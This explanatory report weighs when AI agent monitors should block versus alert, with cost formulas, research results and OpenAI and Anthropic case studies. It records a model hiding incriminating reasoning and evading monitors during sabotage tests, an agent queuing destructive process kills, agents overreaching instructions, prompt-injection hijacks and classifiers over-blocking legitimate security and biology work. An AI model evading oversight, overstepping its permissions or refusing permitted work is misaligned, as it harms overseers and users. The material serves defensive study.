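| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The policy that compared actions succeeded more often than the risk-based policy and handed off less often. But its average score was barely higher than the score for quitting at the start, because a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. An operator who loses only a little time on each failure would value its 45% success rate more highly. The benefit was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available help was having the same model check its own answer.

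Branching needs an environment that researchers can restore exactly. They can reset a simulated kitchen, but an operator whose agent emails real customers would need a realistic test copy of its systems, because a sent email can't be taken back. Collecting both outcomes took about twice as long as collecting one, although in a related experiment, running only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit. Asking people when to intervene isn't an easy substitute. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports that three trained annotators using the same instructions agreed on the right moment only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

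### How many false alarms a reset can afford

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied branching to simulated robot arms. They saved each attempt every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 alternative continuations from the saved points. They define the recoverability horizon as the last point from which the robot still has a reasonable chance of success (at least 50% in the main analysis).

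How long a failing attempt stays recoverable depends on which responses are available. One robot control program failed 66 attempts in the main test. When it could only continue, just 14 of those attempts were ever recoverable, typically until about step 44 of 220. When the robot could also follow a short script (pause, release the object if necessary, pull back and try again), 34 were recoverable, typically until step 64. In other tests, adding the script reduced the number of recoverable attempts.

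An alarm may be worth acting on even after the horizon, since stopping a hopeless attempt saves time. The researchers weighed that saving against the losses from false alarms, assuming an operator who responds to every alarm by resetting the scene and starting again. They counted a reset as 1 unit and a typical successful attempt as 0.1 units.

Take 1,000 attempts by the same program, of which 137 fail and 863 succeed if nobody interferes. Each failure runs until the time limit and costs about 0.23 units. A perfect detector that stopped every failure immediately would save about 31 units. Each false alarm costs about 1.24 units, since the operator has to pay for a reset and a new attempt that may itself fail. The savings therefore cover only 25 false alarms among the 863 good attempts, a rate of 2.9%. In general,

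break-even false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × average saving per failure / cost per false alarm

where p is again the share of attempts that fail. Depending on when the false alarms occur, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put the limit for a perfect detector at 2.8–3.3% for this program and 2.0–2.4% for a second one.

With real monitors, even fewer false alarms cancel out the savings from stopping. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of the first program's failures, but only at step 133 on average, when the attempt had already used more than half of its resources. Stopping at those alarms saved about 11 units per 1,000 attempts, which 9 false alarms would cancel out, a rate of 1.01%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to give a 5% rate on earlier data, but even that rate was too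 high.

Under the two main test conditions, none of the monitors did measurably better than never intervening, although ordinary measures of detection and timing had favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons. With a deliberately weakened control program that failed 34% of the time, one monitor did slightly better than never intervening. This is consistent with the formula, because when more runs fail, the benefit of stopping failures offsets more of the harm from false alarms.

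The weights are assumptions, but the result for the progress monitor held when the researchers weighted a successful attempt at anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 of a reset. Methods such as the one in *Learn then Bet* (2026) can limit how often a monitor intervenes by mistake, but the operator still has to work out what rate of mistakes is acceptable for the response being used.

### Changing the response

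When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with the short recovery script, the damage from the same alarms, measured against never intervening, fell by a factor of 3 to 13. The script takes 20 or 30 steps, equivalent to 0.02 to 0.03 of a reset, so a false alarm wastes far less. Even so, intervening showed no benefit under the main conditions.

For coding agents, a better response did turn a useless alarm into a useful one. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a monitor to stop agents that seemed likely to fail at fixing software bugs, and tested two ways of restarting them. One agent solved 66.6% of the tasks without any interruption. With the monitor at its loosest setting, it stopped about 388 of every 1,000 runs, of which 228 were going to fail and 160 were going to succeed. The figures below follow from the percentages in the study:

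| Response to the same alarms | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net gain per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 66 | 14 | 52 |

In the second version, the agent could inspect the earlier edits when it tried again, and use or discard them. If the monitor had stopped a good attempt by mistake, the agent could recover most of the work.

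The condition from Vasudev and colleagues explains the difference between the two kinds of restart if p, r and d refer only to the stopped runs. About 59% of those runs were going to fail. Restarting from nothing improves the outcome only if that share, p, exceeds 58%, so it barely helps. Keeping the edits lowers the threshold to 23%, but that restart used 44% more computing than leaving the agent alone, compared with 18% more for a restart from nothing.

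Sometimes the best response to an agent's error is to wait. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents operating computers and websites in *When to Intervene?*. Without help, the agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on general computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors on the computer tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If stronger agents continue to fail less and correct themselves more, interrupting them at the first mistake will become harder to justify. The researchers did not test interventions, so the study shows how often waiting could work, but not how it compares with intervening.

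An operator can also reserve automatic responses for the clearest cases. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes two thresholds for a single monitor of coding agents, a strict one for automatic resets and a looser one for alerting a person. In the test, every alarm at the strict threshold was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At the looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. However, about 83% of the runs in the same collection failed, according to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, so a person who received those alerts would learn little more than by assuming that every run would fail.

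### What changes when failures hurt people

These experiments measure unfinished tasks and wasted effort. Every failed robot attempt ran out of time, and a wrong answer about a television star harms nobody. The results are good evidence about ordinary task failure, but they don't show that a monitor should let an agent delete a customer's records.

Even a small harm from each failure can reverse the result for the robots. Per 1,000 attempts, the progress monitor stopped about 121 failures, but its false alarms left the operator about 67 units worse off. The monitor would have broken even if each stopped failure would otherwise have caused damage worth about 0.6 of a reset, or about $3 if a reset costs $5. If only one failure in 1,000 did any damage, that damage would have to cost about $3,000. This assumes that the alarm sounds before the damage happens, which isn't certain because the monitor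 typically waits until step 133.

The condition for interrupting agents changes in the same way. Suppose a finished task is worth V, a share m of runs would do serious harm costing H, and interruption prevents a share k of that harm. Interruption is then worthwhile when

mkH > V × [(1 − p)d − pr]

The right-hand side is the value of the tasks lost. In the worst HotPotQA case, interruption lost about 25.5 tasks in every 100, or $2.55 per run at $10 per task. If one run in 10,000 would do serious harm and interruption prevented 90% of it, interruption would pay for itself even in this case once the harm from such a run exceeded about $28,000, and leaking a company's source code could easily cost more than that.

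But a critic that predicts task failure may not detect such a leak, because an agent can do harm while completing its task, for example by using a password without permission. A monitor that checks for dangerous actions is better for preventing harm and may also disrupt much less work. If it spoiled only one run in 1,000, it would cost about one cent per run, and the harm would need to exceed only about $110 to justify that cost.

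Stepping in looks better in studies that do measure safety. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking agents' tool calls before they ran cut the rate of unsafe calls that went ahead from 10.6% to 7.1%, with no measurable drop in completed tasks, although two-thirds of the unsafe calls still got through. The type of halt also matters. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that ending the whole run after detecting an attack made agents safer but left noticeably more harmless tasks unfinished. Blocking only the unsafe call and telling the agent what was wrong improved safety without this loss.

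*AgentGuard* (2026) reports both benefits and harms from a guard in 300 runs by coding agents. Reviewers judged that the guard made 129 runs safer and 7 less safe, and that it left harmless work unfinished in 55. Most operators would accept that exchange, but danger was far more common in these runs than it should be in ordinary use. In 25 of the 300 runs, or about 8%, the guard left harmless work unfinished without affecting safety. If that rate held where only one run in 1,000 was dangerous, the guard would leave harmless work unfinished in about 80 runs for each one it made safer. It would then be worth using only if the average harm it prevented was greater than the loss from those 80 runs.

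## How do AI companies divide blocking from alerting, and what has each cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic use both halts and alerts, and they have published enough about five of their systems to compare them:

| System | What it looks for | When it checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring of customers' agents | Agents that exceed their instructions | After the action | A stopped conversation or only an alert, depending on how the customer connects |
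| OpenAI's monitoring of its own training and tests | Agents that exceed their instructions | After the action | In serious cases, a page to staff, who pause the work unless they can clear the flag |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Risky actions by an agent | Before the action | A block on that action, and a return to human approval if blocks pile up |
| Classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models | Misuse | Before or during the answer | An answer from a weaker model, or a refusal |
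| Anthropic's self-assessment | Misuse | After the answer | A priority score for human review |

### OpenAI's check on customers' agents

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it added a monitor for agents that use tools. The monitor examines an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs that it misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers all tool use in Astra's external deployment. The company's guide for developers is narrower. It says that coverage depends on the API, the interface through which a customer's software reaches the model:

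| How the customer's software connects | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Stop the conversation |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Send an alert while the agent continues |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because it does not check these requests |

To stop an agent, OpenAI has to recognise that a new request continues the conversation it flagged. If the customer's software sends each request separately, the monitor may detect a problem but can't reliably halt what comes next. It can still send an alert, but only if the customer has set up a server to receive it. A programmer may have chosen how the software connects to OpenAI for convenience, before anyone at the customer's company considered whether a flag should stop the agent.

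The alert gives a reviewer little information. It contains an identification number, which the customer's software uses to look up a general category of concern, and sometimes the category is missing. The reviewer then has to find the agent's actions in the company's own records, which would probably take minutes.

A halt can also disrupt users' work, because they can resume only some of the chats that the monitor stops. On a phone, or for a customer whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation, and the chat ends for good. Users can't resume stopped API conversations either. If a false flag ends a four-hour job near its finish, the customer may have to repeat much of the work and check what the agent left half done.

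OpenAI tells customers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. If users can't tell whether a paused task is safe, OpenAI advises them to leave it stopped.

### Thirty minutes to clear a flag

OpenAI applies a similar default to its own research. In August 2026 it tightened its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra could be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's tool use, reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

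OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have a separate 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

Strictly speaking, this is an alert, because a person has to pause the work. But uncertainty is a reason to stop here, so staff who were 95% sure that a flag was false would still have to pause.

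That makes sense if a pause costs much less than a breach. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and a real breach would cost $50 million. By the earlier formula, p > B/(B + H), pausing costs less on average than continuing if the chance of a real breach is above about 0.1%. Training runs are also easier to resume than many other activities. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring.

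OpenAI's paging rule can be too slow. If the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can continue for an hour, enough time for 360 more tool calls at one every ten seconds. Britain's nuclear regulator says a plant should respond automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. By that standard, OpenAI's rule suits problems that develop slowly, and another safeguard is needed for an agent that could copy secret files in a minute.

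OpenAI also has barriers that limit the damage an agent can do before anyone responds to an alert. It now requires stronger isolation for software that models write and run, and it has designed its networks so that one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself.

The 30-minute rule also depends on serious flags being rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an OpenAI monitor had checked tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, many from deliberate tests. Investigating each for half an hour would take three or four hours a day, whereas the worked example's 1,009 daily flags would take about 500 hours.

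OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees and the monitor may miss the same incidents, and the comparison would not include those.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's monitoring rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools.

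A low number of flags is reassuring only if the monitor would detect misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better than Sol, so the drop in flags is probably not just concealment. Still, the number of flags is weaker evidence than it would be if the model's reasoning were as easy to monitor as before.

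### One command at a time

Claude Code's auto mode stops much less when it detects a problem. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, its classifier doesn't check file reads, because they can't change anything, or edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. It checks all other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

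It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same evidence before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
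| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would block 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduces that to 40, but the system then misses two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The August test with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode missed 11%, used more obviously dangerous commands.

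In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no rewrite that helped more than it hurt.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. A false block usually leads to just one retry, so the system can tolerate very low precision. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would make about 48 false blocks for each dangerous action it caught, and only 2% of its blocks would be correct. If each retry costs 50 cents, blocking is still worthwhile once the average harm from a dangerous action exceeds about $24. If each false block ended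 the session and cost $20, the harm would have to exceed about $960.

The system returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, to guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, compared with about 235 if only the first stage were used. Three false blocks in a row should be extremely rare if the errors are independent, but an agent that keeps attempting the same legitimate task will probably be wrongly blocked each time. If it reaches either limit when nobody is available to ask, as in an automated overnight job, the program stops.

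Auto mode gives some warnings too, but to the agent. If a web page or file seems to contain hostile instructions, a separate detector adds a warning and lets the agent read the content anyway. If an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent whose work looks suspicious, the classifier attaches a warning to the results. Anthropic blocks actions that could directly do damage, but mostly lets information through with a warning.

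Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users can't approve these actions in auto mode, so they have to leave it or run the command by hand. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

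In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A monitor that checked afterwards might have been too late to save some of the jobs.

### Rerouting and the people it stops

With misuse, a company is less likely to get a second chance. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, along with suspected "distillation", which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Users saw a notice about the switch, and Anthropic later changed the fallback for biology to the newer Opus 5. According to claudekit, a site that tracks Claude's release notes, software that connects through the API gets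 a refusal unless its developer has turned on a fallback model, so a flag that is a mild inconvenience in one product can block the request completely in another.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average across all users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a microbiologist at launch would have seen one for almost every question about work.

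Security staff had a similar problem. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), which they also block.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
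- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

Anthropic acknowledges that penetration testers do legitimate work, but it blocks them because its classifier can't distinguish authorised tests from unauthorised ones. The company defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so its statistics count stopping an authorised test as a correct result. The cost formulas count it as a false block, since the tester loses useful work and no harm was coming.

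Complaints followed quickly. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that customers and researchers had triggered the safeguards with their first message. The headline is misleading, because Anthropic's 5% figure covers all triggers, not just absurd ones like “Hello”. The reports are also second-hand, so they are better evidence that such blocks happened than of how often they did.

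*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by the developer paddo (2026), describes a less visible drawback of blocking. In July, many users believed that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users who see only worse answers can't tell whether a classifier wrongly blocked their request or the model itself is bad.

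paddo also points to an unusually direct measurement of what false blocks cost. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 points lower. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although according to paddo the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Benchmark tasks are harder than most everyday requests, so an ordinary user probably loses less.

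Notifying users of each switch also has a drawback. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Fable 5 at first deliberately and secretly gave worse answers to users suspected of building competing models. After protests, Anthropic changed to visible rerouting and warned that this would produce more false positives. Hidden responses give attackers less to learn from, but an honest user who triggers one may rely on a bad answer. If the block is visible, that user at least knows to look elsewhere.

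Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. After the August update to its biology classifier, it acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research because it continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. For the later Fable 5.1, Kelly, writing on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its cybersecurity safeguards would interrupt the average Claude Code session about 60% less often than before. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the avoided interruptions may have been correct. Anthropic said separately that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

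The current model, released in November, keeps the same division. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has recently expanded the two verification programmes that handle these applications.

Verification reduces false blocks by providing information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. Suppose 1% of flagged chemistry questions from the public are harmful, compared with 0.01% of those from verified laboratories. If a false block costs $20 and answering a harmful question costs $10,000, blocking is worthwhile only when more than 0.2% of flagged questions are harmful. The company should then block the public's flagged questions and answer the laboratories', even though the classifier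 is equally accurate for both groups. But applying for verification takes time, and someone who works alone may find it harder than a large laboratory to prove a legitimate purpose. Verification also has to be good enough to keep out the people the classifier is meant to stop.

### Flags that wait for review

Anthropic uses a different approach for misuse that shows up over many conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation.

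On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both detection rates are measured against another AI system's judgement, so they don't count misuse that both systems overlook.

A 1% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a monitor that blocks outputs. If Claude had a million conversations a day and 1,000 were harmful, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 7% of its flags would be right. Reading all the flagged conversations would also take a large staff.

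Anthropic addresses this by looking for patterns in the flags. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. This should help separate honest users from harmful ones. An honest user who has 20 conversations in a day has only about a one in 1,000 chance of three or more false flags, assuming errors are independent, though as before that is a poor assumption for toxicologists. A user with 20 harmful conversations would typically collect about 16 flags.

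Self-assessment also adds less than 2% to the computation, because the conversation is still in the computer's memory when Claude finishes its answer. A separate safety model that rereads the whole conversation can add nearly a quarter, according to 凤凰网.

Anthropic found that self-assessment worked poorly as a real-time block. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message triggered the block and try again. A silent flag gives them no such feedback. This is a good reason to prefer alerts for catching persistent offenders, but an alert doesn't prevent harm from the first answer.

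The method found more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it helped the company shut down a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment and romance scams. Some of the misuse it found had been missed by other safety tools. But the first case shows how much misuse can accumulate when nothing stops an account immediately. The amount of harm depends heavily on how many of those requests Claude refused, which the total does not show.

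Later review also requires storing people's conversations. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs staff access to the data and doesn't train new models on it. The requirement applies even to businesses that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, whether or not a monitor ever flags them.

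### When nobody acts on a flag

A company can lose both blocking and alerting at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors, hired through outside vendors, used Claude with a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the blocks on dangerous biology and chemistry requests. It also turned off logging, so no reviewer heard about anything the classifiers flagged.

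Contractors who test a model's safeguards may have good reasons to work without blocks, but this bypass left no record and no substitute protection, unlike a well-managed bypass in a process plant. Because the logs were off, Anthropic could not go straight to the flagged exchanges and later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages instead. Trusting the users was a poor replacement for monitoring outputs because, according to The Next Web, many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about.

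In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In Raine v. OpenAI, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or notified his parents.

OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. The company had introduced parental controls in September 2025. If its systems detect possible self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, trained staff review the case and can notify the parent.

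If the Raines' account is right, detection worked but no response followed, so q was zero however accurate the classifier was. Ending the chat at every flag would not necessarily have been safe, because someone in crisis who suddenly loses the conversation may be more isolated. The parental notice brings in a person who can help, and hundreds of flags in one account are far stronger grounds for it than a single ambiguous message.

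A monitor can also respond to the user directly. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and directs the user towards support. The classifier can be sensitive because a novelist who is wrongly flagged only sees an unnecessary message. But users may not use the support they are shown, so the most serious cases may still need a human response.

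### What the companies share and where they differ

Both companies use lightweight checks to decide where to run more resource-intensive ones, and both eventually hand unresolved cases to a person. They also combine halts and alerts internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists after-the-fact monitoring of its staff's AI use separately from blocking measures, which include classifiers, restricted environments and reviews of proposed code changes.

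For agents, the main difference is how much a flag stops. OpenAI's monitor stops the whole conversation and acts late, but it can examine a long sequence of actions that look harmless individually. Auto mode stops a single action before it does damage, but it has to decide quickly and may miss a plan spread over many steps.

The companies also differ on what a monitor should read. OpenAI includes the agent's reasoning because it may reveal a bad intention before any action does. Anthropic's auto mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes everything else Claude writes so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In its tests, including that text and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, and Astra's greater control over its written reasoning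 is a reason to use both.

Direct comparisons of the companies' products are scarce. Anthropic commissioned one from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, an attacker used web pages or other content to try to hijack a coding agent. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models. In OpenAI's Codex, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a permission mode called Auto-review, and 19% succeeded when Sol had full access.

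Auto mode's apparent advantage comes mostly from the Claude models themselves, since fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against them even with no permission checks. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, whereas Auto-review prevented about 95 of the 137 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence of what a monitor adds in Codex than in Claude Code. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

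OpenAI can respond to suspected misuse with something between answering normally and blocking. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An alert about an account can thus make later answers more cautious without closing the account. A wrongly flagged user loses only some borderline answers.

The companies' approaches to agents may also grow more alike. OpenAI's internal monitor checked coding agents after they acted, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

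## How reliable must an AI monitor be before it may block?

It can be worth letting a monitor block actions even if it misses one dangerous action in six, as long as nobody relies on it alone. Anthropic lets auto mode block an agent's actions even though it missed 17% of the dangerous ones in one test. Process engineers would reject an automatic shutdown system that failed that often, because even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a failure rate below 10%. But whether a monitor should block or only alert depends largely on its false-positive rate. Its miss rate determines how much harm still gets through, and therefore what other safeguards the operator needs.

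### Why the SIL table doesn't fit

The AI service in the worked example produces ten harmful outputs a day, so its monitor must catch 3,650 a year. If the monitor misses 10% of them, 365 get through. To let only one through a year, it needs a miss rate of 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03%.

A miss rate of 0.03% falls in the SIL 3 band of the table for rare demands. A plant with that failure rate and one demand a year would expect one failure in 3,650 years, whereas the AI service would have one every year. For frequent demands, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. One miss a year is about 1.1 per 10,000 hours, more than ten times the SIL 1 limit. To reach SIL 1, the monitor would have to miss no more than one harmful output in about 42,000, or one every 11 years.

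Even the hourly measure fits AI monitors awkwardly, because engineers designed it for equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it. A classifier can miss one harmful output and catch the next. The number it misses each year also depends on traffic, so the same monitor would miss ten times as many harmful outputs at a service that produces ten times as many.

A SIL also covers more than a failure rate. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that engineers judge hardware by its measured random failures, but software has to meet a SIL through increasingly rigorous development methods. A company that measured a 0.03% miss rate would still have to show how it designed and tested the monitor and how it controls changes to it. Without those controls, the measurement might describe a version the company no longer uses.

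The draft third edition of IEC 61508 clarifies the difference between the safety integrity level (SIL) a function requires and the "systematic capability" its design achieves, which is how well the design and development process guard against built-in faults. The draft also sets out how independent a safety function's assessors must be.

Standards bodies have not yet settled how to certify AI in this way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, notes that mature safety standards didn't cover AI and that some prohibited it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements as well as guidance. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the draft new edition of IEC 61508 covers one class of AI software by itself and a second class only in combination with TS 22440. A language model used as a monitor is unlikely to fall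 in the first class, because existing methods rely on engineers being able to write a specification and check the software against it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date.

### Objections to borrowing from plants

The most basic objection is that AI errors are systematic. A valve jams at an unpredictable moment, but a classifier that misses a certain wording today will probably miss it tomorrow. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors. An average miss rate can therefore be misleading. If one harmful request gets past the monitor and its sender submits it 500 times in a year, the service has 500 misses instead of one.

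The traffic a monitor checks also changes over time. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that machines usually wear out slowly, while an AI model can "age" quickly when its data changes. For example, a model may misjudge the tone of social media posts after slang evolves. Myklebust and colleagues list missing data and changes to the software that feeds the AI as further causes. Retraining may help, but it also changes the behaviour that engineers originally tested.

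Attackers make this worse because they search for misses. A blocked attacker will try something else, whereas the pressure in a vessel doesn't rise in a new way because the last automatic shutdown worked. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to this year's.

The monitor may also share blind spots with the model it checks, just as two monitors built on similar models may. A trick that makes the model comply may then get its output past the monitor too. Newer models can be harder to monitor, so a monitor that passed its tests with one model may fail with the next.

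Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who draw on experience with aircraft and other critical systems, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that random testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) provide very low confidence, because nobody understands in detail how the model works. Extreme risks can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour. In their view, engineers need different methods of design and proof to reach that level, because applying everyday methods more diligently won't be enough.

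### What is still useful without the label

Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless think AI developers should borrow from safety engineering. They recommend "guards", separate checkers that engineers can verify thoroughly even when they can't verify the main system. A guard works best when checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system can monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling everything inside the reactor.

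An AI company could enforce a fixed rule, outside the model, that stops any agent from writing to the live customer database. Engineers can test that rule by ordinary methods, whereas a classifier that judges whether a command "looks destructive" is much harder to verify. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate, verifiable monitor of this kind for AI components in cars. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body DIN, the scope of TS 22440 includes conventional safeguards for AI systems.

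An operator can tolerate a higher miss rate by reducing the demand rate. If better training cut the service's harmful outputs from ten a day to one, the monitor could miss 0.27% of them, rather than 0.03%, and still limit misses to one a year.

An operator can also divide a limit among several parts of a system. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), the researcher Li Bo describes plans to do this in an international standard for AI in vehicles. Engineers would start with a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of autonomous driving and divide it among the AI subsystems. An AI company with a limit of one serious miss a year could likewise allot half to its chatbot and half to its agents, then work out the miss rate each monitor needs.

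Regular tests are useful, as they are in an industrial plant, because a broken monitor that raises no flags looks the same as a working monitor that has nothing to flag.

None of this requires a safety integrity level (SIL) certificate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) treats measures such as an agent's rate of unsafe actions, and whether people can interrupt it, as possible evidence for a safety analysis, but it does not present the framework as a safety standard.

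### How many test cases are enough?

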